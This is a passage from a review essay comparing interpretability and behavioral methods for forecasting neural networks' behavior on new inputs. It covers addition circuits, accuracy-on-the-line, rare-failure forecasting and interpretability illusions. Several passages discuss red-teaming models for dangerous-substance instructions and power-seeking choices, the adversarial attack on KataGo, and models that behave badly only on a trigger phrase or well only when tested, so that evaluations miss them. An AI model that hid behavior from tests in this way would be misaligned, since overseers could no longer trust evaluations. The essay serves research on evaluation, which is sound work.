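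It is also unclear whether Quirke and Barez predicted the failure before they observed it. In their introduction, they write that they predicted it by analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. But in the main text they describe finding it in graphs of the network's errors during training, and they had already added extra carry chains to the training data. Those additions also mean that the difficult sums were rare but in-distribution. Anyone who knows how to add might have tested 99,999 + 1 without looking inside the network.

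The sequel gives better evidence that the failure came from the network's design. The one-layer network got 12,621 of a million five-digit sums wrong, and adding more heads or more examples of long carry chains did not solve the problem. Networks with two layers and three heads got between zero and three sums wrong per million, for numbers of up to 13 digits.

The accurate networks sort each place into one of three cases: its digits produce a carry, they do not, or they sum to nine, so the result depends on the places to the right. The networks then resolve the uncertain cases. In 555 + 446, the tens and hundreds each sum to nine, so the carry from the units passes through both to the thousands. Quirke and colleagues found the parts needed for this method in all 27 of their accurate networks that could add.

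This method always gives the correct sum, so it correctly predicts nearly every answer the networks give. But it can't predict which three sums in a million one of the 12-digit networks will get wrong, or explain why a 14-digit network got 199 wrong. The circuit in GPT-2 had the same limitation, since it matched the network's right answers much better than its errors.

### Chaining two facts and comparing them

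In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang (not the Wang of the GPT-2 study) and colleagues asked whether a transformer could learn to reason with facts stored in its weights. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts that each linked one invented entity to another.

One task was to chain two facts. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the network should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". The training data included every fact on its own, but the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of all training chains. They then tested the network on new chains. In-distribution chains combined facts that had appeared in other training chains, and out-of-distribution chains combined facts that had been kept out.

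The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it could complete at most 9.2% of the new in-distribution chains. With around 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on them, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. But it never learned to complete the out-of-distribution chains, even after two million steps.

The circuit explains the difference. The lower layers retrieve the first fact, so "Michelle" is available by layer 5. The upper layers then retrieve Michelle's birth year. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they use. Training favors making that copy only for facts that appear as the second step of a chain. The facts that the researchers set aside are stored only in the lower layers, so the upper layers cannot retrieve them. As this account implies, the network still found the right intermediate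 entity in the out-of-distribution chains, but then failed at the second step.

The other task was to compare two entities, for example by age. The network had failed at chaining, which also requires two facts, but it succeeded at comparison even with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The lower layers retrieve both ages in parallel and the upper layers compare them, so one copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough.

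These explanations are satisfying but are not forecasts, because Wang and colleagues observed both outcomes before examining the circuits to find out why they differed.

Their proposed repair is closer to a real prediction. If chaining fails because the upper layers cannot use facts stored in the lower layers, letting both halves of the network share the same weights should help. The researchers built a network whose first four layers shared their weights with its last four, and it began to complete the out-of-distribution chains, though it learned them much more slowly than the in-distribution ones. This result supports the explanation, but sharing also halves the number of separate weights in the layers, and the researchers do not report a control that reduced the number of weights without connecting the two halves.

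The circuit also implies that the original network should complete a chain whose first fact never appeared in a training chain, as long as the second fact was a second step in training. The network should fail if the fact absent from training chains comes second instead. The main test could not show this difference, because neither fact in its out-of-distribution chains had appeared in a training chain. Testing the two mixed cases separately would distinguish this mechanism from a general inability to handle unfamiliar chains.

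### Why larger networks are harder

So far, researchers have had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and shows how, in principle, to build a proof automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a tool like a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a network with one shared list of features. The proof follows the error in that description from layer to layer:

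εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, δₗ is the new error introduced there, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error. If every layer can double an existing error and adds a new one of 0.01, the total after ten layers could be as high as 10.23, about a thousand times the error introduced at any single layer. Real errors may largely cancel, but the bound must hold even if they don't.

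The main test of the method used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative within individual MLP layers but guaranteed nothing about the whole model. Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid these overlaps reduced them considerably, but training too strongly against them made its description of the model less accurate. Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only the model's performance on a given dataset, not its behavior on new text.

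A proof also needs an exact definition of success. We can define success exactly for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but not for one that answers open-ended questions truthfully or harmlessly. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC hopes to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, which would require an exact definition of dangerous behavior.

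Mechanisms found in small networks may not exist in large ones. Quirke and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining memorized results with rough estimates of size, and they do not claim that their exact method applies to such models.

Even networks with only a few hundred parameters can be hard to understand fully. As of January 2026, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Another network, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, such as tracking the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the small errors in ARC's approximations matter more as the neurons become more complex. ARC could not use this partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as by running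 it on random inputs, and would consider doing so a major research breakthrough.

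## Forecasts made without looking inside

Widely used language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network that researchers fully understand. Someone who only wants to predict such a model's behavior could reasonably ignore its internals and study its past behavior, what its developers trained it to do, and what the new task requires. This works even when the weights are secret, and usually takes far less effort than finding a circuit.

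Training rewards a network for its outputs, whatever computation produces them, so a forecast based on what training rewards should hold for any mechanism that would have earned the same reward. A forecast derived from one mechanism can fail when the network uses another, and GPT-2 small, for example, seems to pick out names in different ways depending on their order. Some earlier comparisons also favor forecasting without looking inside. AI agents that had read only a transcript judged the effects of edits as well as agents with tools for reading a model's internals, and software that blurred text protected CLIP better than disabling the heads that read it.

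McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue for predicting language models' behavior from "what we have trained them to be". They compare this with biology. Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds each year and find them again months later, so one would expect them to have an excellent memory for places, even without examining their brains. In tests, they remember places better than scrub jays, which depend much less on hidden seeds. McCoy and colleagues claim that a model's training goal is a good source of predictions, not that it explains everything about the model.

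### Errors predicted from the training objective

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text. From this, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in such text, and when the right answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the question to matter less. They predicted these effects even on tasks where probability should make no difference, such as decoding a cipher by a fixed rule.

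Their reasoning about answers uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message fits a given piece of cipher text, so the first factor should determine the answer. But if a model estimates this factor imperfectly, several messages will remain possible, and the second factor will favor the most ordinary one. McCoy and colleagues do not suggest that models calculate the two factors separately.

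One of the ciphers, rot-13, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and is often used online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When given the same sentence in rot-12, a much rarer cipher that moves each letter 12 places, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The table gives some of GPT-4's average results.

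| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common version: 42% | Rare version: 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probable question: 21% | Improbable question: 11% |

The comparisons are careful. The researchers made the improbable sentences by taking probable ones from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffling the words. They also checked that GPT-4 could spell, and it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly. But the predictions concern only which of two cases is harder. The training objective doesn't imply that accuracy on the cipher should fall to 13% rather than 40%.

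OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems as well as to predict text, which made it a further test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 still decoded probable messages better than improbable ones, with accuracy ranging from 92% down to 47%. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. In the initial tests, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

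McCoy and colleagues would expect this mix of improvement and remaining weakness from a model with both kinds of training. That is reasonable, but the same explanation would fit almost any result between GPT-4's strong sensitivity and none. The theory doesn't predict how much reasoning training it takes to remove the effect, which one would need to know to forecast the behavior of the stronger reasoning models that followed.

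### Accuracy that falls along a line

Past performance can sometimes predict the size of a drop as well as its direction. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. The shifted data was out-of-distribution relative to the models' training. It included new versions of old test sets, pictures with artificial fog, and satellite photographs from later years. The two accuracies often followed a simple rule:

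Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The slope a and the constant b depend on the two datasets, but hardly on the model. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-10.1, a later remake. The models ranged from modern neural networks to much older methods that compare a new picture with stored ones. Their mechanisms must differ greatly, but predicting how far each model's accuracy would fall didn't require knowing them.

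The rule fails for some changes. It did not hold when random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 pictures, although it did when fog was added. It failed most clearly on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumors. Among models that were right on 95% of images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation.

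Drawing the line also requires the right answers for a sample of the new data, which can be expensive to obtain. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoided this by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. They plotted agreement on new data against agreement on familiar data. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same one.

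For CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy line has a = 0.842 and b = −0.216, and the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network that is right on 95% of familiar pictures should therefore score 87.9% on the new ones according to the accuracy line, and 88.6% according to the agreement line. The two forecasts are further apart for CIFAR-10.2, another remake, at 83.6% and 87.6%. On the datasets where agreement followed a line, the method's average error was two percentage points or less.

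Users can sometimes tell that the method's estimate is unreliable without having the right answers. On Camelyon17, for example, accuracy didn't follow a line, but neither did agreement, which can be measured without those answers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models. The matching lines appear only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues found no obvious reason for them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither relation holds under every kind of change.

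Measuring agreement also requires running the networks on the new inputs. It therefore estimates how often the answers the networks have already given are right, which isn't quite a forecast. Both methods predict only average accuracy, which is enough for choosing a model but doesn't show which of its answers to trust.

### Matching a question's demands to a model's abilities

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a model would answer individual questions correctly. They wrote guides for scoring a question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding other people's beliefs. A score of 0 means the question makes no such demand, and the highest level is 5 or more. A language model then used the guides to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

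A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on each model's past successes and failures, using the 18 demand scores and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

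Across 15 language models, the demand-based predictor had an average AUC-ROC of 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks. This fell to 0.81 when the researchers left whole tasks out of training, and to 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. The left-out questions were out-of-distribution for the predictor, though not necessarily for the language models. A version of Llama trained to predict success from a question's text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on new ones. Training it took 300 hours on a GPU for each model studied, while training the demand-based predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor once the questions had scores. The demand-based predictor's predicted probabilities were also closer to the real success rates.

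These are forecasts in the strict sense, since the predictor needs only the question and the model's record on other questions. The Llama study of prices and name-tracking did not compare its method with this kind of predictor, and Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor only with other methods that ignore internals, so the two approaches have still not been compared on the same questions.

Some of the failures in the Llama study would probably also be hard to forecast from a question's demands. Replacing a dollar sign with another currency symbol makes a question slightly less typical but hardly changes the reasoning or knowledge it requires, so the predicted chance of success should barely move. On new benchmarks, the predictor's score fell more for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, than for the others. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their questions covered too few combinations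 of demands and that too few were hard enough for the best models.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A predictor of this kind can be accurate on ordinary questions and still miss a failure that happens once in a million queries. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such rare failures by using more information from each test query.

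Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that produces a refusal today might produce a harmful answer on another attempt. The researchers call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. A test in which every query produces a refusal seems to show nothing, but the elicitation probabilities can show how close some queries came to succeeding. To extend the highest of these probabilities to a larger number of queries, the researchers convert each p into a score:

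ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Statistical theory implies that the upper tails of many distributions settle into one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for which

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n should exceed, and reversing the conversion gives the corresponding probability:

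ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it should shrink to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing the harmful answer, although no query in the test came close to that.

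Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average size of the errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
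|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for a dangerous substance | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

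The third row of the table matters because a risk that looks small for any single query adds up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

This is useful evidence that developers can forecast some failures before seeing any, without examining how the model works. But the method applies only to more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behavior. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, so extending the line to billions of queries is still a guess. Each forecast is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, because the line is fitted to only ten scores.

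### A contest between searching and modeling

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared searching for inputs that produce a rare output with modeling the network's internal values. Each method estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would give a particular token the highest score on random text of a given kind, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the network only 65,536 times, so simple random sampling would nearly always have found no input that produced the token.

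The search methods draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the rare output more likely than the original distribution p does. They then correct for this by weighting each success:

probability of the output = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if x produces the output, otherwise 0]

If the search makes an input 10,000 times as likely as before, finding it counts as 1/10,000 of a success. One method adjusts each token's probability separately, while the other changes one token at a time and can find combinations that work together.

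The main internal method records each input's activation vector just before the network's final scores. It splits each vector into two parts, the component along a direction that favors the rare token and the remainder, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this could give about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, enough to include some that produce the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

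Both search methods beat the internal methods on average, and the main internal method beat random sampling. This result supports working with inputs, but it does not clearly show that behavior is a better basis for prediction than internals, because the search methods also require access to the weights. They choose new tokens using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output score. The main internal method treats the network's last internal values as a cloud of points and does not use the mechanism that computed them.

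Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which search would fail, a network that computes SHA-256. This standard function scrambles any input into a string of 256 apparently random bits, so finding an input that gives one particular string would be practically impossible. But anyone who knew that the network computed SHA-256 could treat the string as random and estimate its probability immediately.

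A later study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), suggests that the contest was closer than it first appeared. Wu and Hilton's scoring method could not handle estimates of exactly zero, which search often returned, so they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the contest with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. They also introduced an internal method that approaches the rare output in stages, much as you could estimate a one-in-a-billion chance by multiplying nine successive chances of one in ten.

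When the rule penalized high and low estimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older internal method on the two-layer model. When the rule penalized low estimates much more, the older internal method did better than the new one because the older method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. The new method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, because the distribution it fitted to the internal values did not match their real extremes.

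*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) estimates a network's behavior without running it on any inputs. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it. It tracks the average of the internal values, how they vary together, and some finer features of their distribution. For rare events in networks with four hidden layers, the method had an error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than random sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation.

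Those networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a simple bell curve. Extending the method to trained networks remains an open problem. The researchers conjecture that calculation from the weights can match any other way of estimating a network's average behavior, provided one also knows how training selected the weights. If they are right, search had the advantage in the 2024 contest because current methods for using internals are poor, not because of any underlying principle. So far, the evidence for the conjecture comes from networks with no practical use.

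### How an adversary beat KataGo

Some of the most striking failures have come from adversarial search, in which researchers look for inputs that defeat a network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The opponent learned to win by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and it could win even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. KataGo's earlier record against strong opponents would have led anyone to expect it to keep winning.

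One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. This showed that the weakness was not specific to KataGo and did not depend on moves that only a machine could find. The researchers discovered it by training an opponent, without any account of a circuit to guide them. They did not examine how KataGo's internal values respond to ring-shaped groups until a later revision of the paper.

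KataGo's developer then trained the program on positions from such attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this did not remove the weakness. A new opponent still won 65% of its games against the retrained program. The developer added positions from that opponent to the training too, but another version, which used a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% of its games with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. These rates are lower than against the original program, so the training helped somewhat.

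Search found a failure that KataGo's ordinary record gave no reason to expect, without any theory of how the program works. But the examples it found were a poor guide to the rest of the weakness. A repair based on the cause of KataGo's mistakes with ring-shaped groups might also have covered the new versions, though nobody has shown this. Search also cannot establish that no failure exists, since it may have missed one. Jones and colleagues add that optimizing for a failure can find examples too rare ever to occur in use.

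### Networks that give the same answers so far

Two networks can give the same outputs on every observed input but differ on a new one, as the counting and nesting bracket checkers do. A method that uses only those observations must make the same forecast for both networks, so it will be wrong for at least one, and adding more inputs on which they agree cannot fix this.

Knowing how the networks were trained does not always help. Some of Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers treated new strings very differently even though only their random starting weights differed. The tumor classifiers are a looser example, because two models that are both 95% accurate may make different mistakes, which might give some hint of how they will perform at a new hospital.

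More detailed observations can separate some networks that otherwise look the same. If two models both refuse 100 harmful requests, their elicitation probabilities may show that one came much closer to complying. But this works only if the tendency to fail is detectable on the inputs tested. A model that behaves badly only when it reads a particular phrase may show no sign of this on text without the phrase, and a model that behaves well only when it is being tested may show no sign of this during tests. The tail of either model's elicitation probabilities would then look like that of a harmless model, however many such queries the developers tried.

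Trying new kinds of input helps only if someone thinks of the right kind or a search happens to reach it. Inspecting the weights is another option, because two networks of the same design must have different weights if they respond differently to even one input. But a researcher has to recognize which part of the weights will matter on an input nobody has tried, and a description built from familiar inputs may omit that part.

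## Why a mechanism found on familiar inputs may not hold on new ones

Knowledge of a network's mechanism seems to offer something that past behavior cannot, because the weights stay the same whatever the input. The argument has four steps:

1. A trained network has the same weights on new inputs as on familiar ones.
2. The weights and the input together determine the score of every possible output.
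3. The mechanism is the computation that the weights carry out.
4. Therefore, someone who knows the mechanism can work out the scores for a new input.

The first two steps hold for any network whose developers have stopped training it, but "mechanism" means different things in steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means the full computation, which for a network like GPT-2 nobody can follow without having a computer run it. In step 4 it means a description short enough for a person to use, such as "discard the repeated name and output the other one", which researchers inferred from certain sentences. Because its weights are fixed, GPT-2 will compute the same function on new inputs, but the description may not match that function there.

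*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expresses this formally by treating an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions q about the network. The explanation's error is

L(e) = average over q of D(true answer, e's answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The questions concern a chosen distribution of inputs, and the paper defines the system to explain as the network together with that distribution. New inputs therefore make a new system, even with the same weights. Asking fewer kinds of question never helps to single out an explanation, since every explanation that fitted perfectly before will still fit, and others may join it. A researcher who studies one sentence template therefore has more rival explanations to choose from than one who studies many.

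In a pilot study reported in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the evidence supported. One common pattern was to generalize from a single distribution of inputs. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than the findings themselves.

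### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists and social scientists face a similar problem when they study one population to learn about another. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in his book *Across the Boundaries*, calls it the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple version. Suppose that in population A, X causes Y by way of Z:

X → Z → Y

Suppose X causes Y in population A through an intermediate step, Z. To conclude that X also causes Y in population B, one should check that the same mechanism operates there, which means establishing that X causes Z in B and that Z causes Y in B. But anyone who has established both already knows that X causes Y in B and no longer needs the evidence from A.

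Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in A, then compare A and B only at the stages where they are likely to differ, preferably late stages that the whole effect must pass through. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, explains Steel's main example. Aflatoxin, a poison from mold, causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble, so they compared how the three species process it. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively but rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to its effect on humans.

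Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this is still circular, because once researchers have studied the relevant stages in humans, the rat studies are redundant. That seems too strong, because knowing how human cells process aflatoxin doesn't by itself show that people who eat it will get cancer. The rat studies supply the evidence connecting the two.

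Other objections to predicting from mechanisms are harder to answer. Doctors expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took one of two such drugs had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest after ten months, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had activated another mechanism that nobody suspected. Mechanisms learned in a laboratory may also work differently outside it. And some drugs have opposite effects in different patients. For example, some epilepsy drugs occasionally cause seizures.

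Howick and colleagues still think mechanisms can help, often as a warning. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so knowing this one step of the mechanism gave doctors reason to doubt that the trial results would extend to these patients. It would not have been enough to show that the drug was safe.

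### How a network differs from a patient

Researchers can copy a network, run it on any input, record every internal value, and repeat the run with one value changed. According to Khosrowi, populations can differ in the values of variables, in the strength of their effects, and in which variables affect which. A single network has the same weights and connections on familiar and new inputs, so only the values can differ. But a short description of the network omits most of its connections. If a component that was inactive on familiar inputs begins to affect the answer on new ones, its effect will look like a new causal link to someone using the description.

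A researcher can check whether a mechanism holds on a new input by running the network, but the run also reveals the answer, so the check is useless for forecasting. Khosrowi distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which is inferring what caused an effect that has already occurred, from predictive extrapolation, which is inferring what an untried intervention will do. The aflatoxin case was attributive, since people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing helps little with prediction when researchers rely on the observational statistics that economists prefer. Nobody can inspect the late stages of a process that hasn't happened yet. Forecasts about a network have the same difficulty, but warnings raised while it runs do not.

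Researchers can partly avoid this by inspecting a few inputs of a new kind and drawing conclusions about the rest. They can also run only part of the network and use the mechanism to predict what the later layers will do. In LLaMA-2, for example, the first layer's output on a strange sequence should indicate whether later layers will treat a token in the middle as if it came first. Both methods still require someone to think of the new kind of input.

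### Silent components and changed roles

A single unit can show how a description comes to omit something important. Suppose its output is

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the list of values that the unit reads, u·x is a weighted sum of them, and b is a threshold. If u·x never exceeds b on the inputs a researcher studies, the unit's output is always zero and ablating it changes nothing. On an input that pushes u·x above b, it starts to contribute.

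Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted groups of 24 such units in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They set each threshold just above the unit's highest value on their test prompts, so the models' decisions on those prompts did not change. Testing the altered models on the same prompts, even with the units ablated, would not reveal that the units mattered. A similar omission occurred naturally in GPT-2's name-tracking circuit, at the position of Mary's repeated name.

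A component can also stay active but change its role, as some heads in the bracket classifiers did on new strings. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites an earlier study of language models in which the examples that most activated a neuron suggested conflicting meanings in different datasets.

### Interventions that use an abnormal pathway

Interventions are the usual way to confirm a mechanism, but they can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a pair of internal values that, plotted as a point, always lies within a circle of radius r. If a researcher takes the first value from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r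 from its center. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produce such states. These states are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if they activate a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output y always equals the input x, because h₃ passes x to the output. The unit h₁ also contains x but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

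Suppose a researcher guesses that the network stores its input in the sum h₁ + h₂. This sum is 1 when the input is 1, and 5 when the input is 5. To test the guess, the researcher runs the network on 1, changes the sum to 5 and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1. This makes h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as the guess implies. But the guess is wrong about how the network normally works. The intervention used information from h₁, which the network ignores, to activate h₂, which the network does not normally use.

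Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2's name-tracking task. They searched in two places for a single direction that encodes which name comes first. The table shows how much of the logit difference disappeared when they replaced the values along each direction with those from a sentence with the names in the other order. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name's logit was higher on average.

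| Place in GPT-2 | Direction found | Only the part that relevant later steps can read | All values at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Main list of numbers after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect came from a part that cannot influence the output on its own, and replacing everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The other direction passed both checks, so the search method can also find real parts of the mechanism.

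In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the MLP direction made GPT-2 output the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also apply the check to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network, and find that it loses 80% of its effect. By the same calculation, the misleading direction loses only 60%, so the check cannot identify the normal pathway there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes would swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix values from separate components.

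Wu and colleagues prefer to call the effect a fact about the geometry of the network's values. For prediction, what we call the effect matters less than whether the network ever uses the pathway on ordinary inputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines one variable as a direct cause of another if a possible intervention on the first would change the second with everything else held fixed. By this definition h₂ is a cause of y, although it does nothing in any normal run. Showing that an intervention on a component changes the output therefore doesn't establish that the component will affect the output when no one intervenes.

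Liu and Chen tested how often searches use such pathways, on tasks such as continuing "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In models with planted units that produced unusual values in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions found by searching for a controlling direction worked mainly through those units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on such values. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions most likely to contain the real signal. The problem may therefore be uncommon in practice, but a search that selects only for the right answer does nothing to exclude abnormal pathways.

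### Whether a mechanism can show its own limits

Perhaps a good description of a mechanism also shows where the mechanism will fail, as knowledge of the liver did for benoxaprofen. Some known mechanisms, such as the carry rule in the small addition network and the three-step rule in GPT-2, imply that the network will make mistakes.

It is much harder to tell from a description where the network will stop matching it. Nothing in the three-step rule suggests that the object someone gives might matter, and researchers had to measure longer lines to learn where the helix for Llama's character counts stops fitting. The clearest exceptions are ARC's ten-weight network, where the description omits nothing that could control the output on another input, and the compact proofs, which assume the worst case for whatever they leave out.

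For a larger network, researchers could record each neuron's range on familiar inputs and distrust their description of the network whenever a neuron leaves its range. Liu and Chen's detector similarly forces neurons back into their familiar ranges and measures how much of the decision disappears. When planted units caused unusual values in individual neurons, the detector distinguished successful interventions that worked through those units from other successful interventions with an AUC-ROC of 0.82 to 1.00. After Liu and Chen spread the effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so that only the combination was unusual, the AUC-ROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Checking combinations as well helped in some models but not in others.

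A range check also requires running the network on the input, so it can flag an input but can't predict the network's behavior in advance. Joshi and colleagues list a related open question, which is whether researchers can work out, before they edit a model, which inputs the edit should carry over to.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

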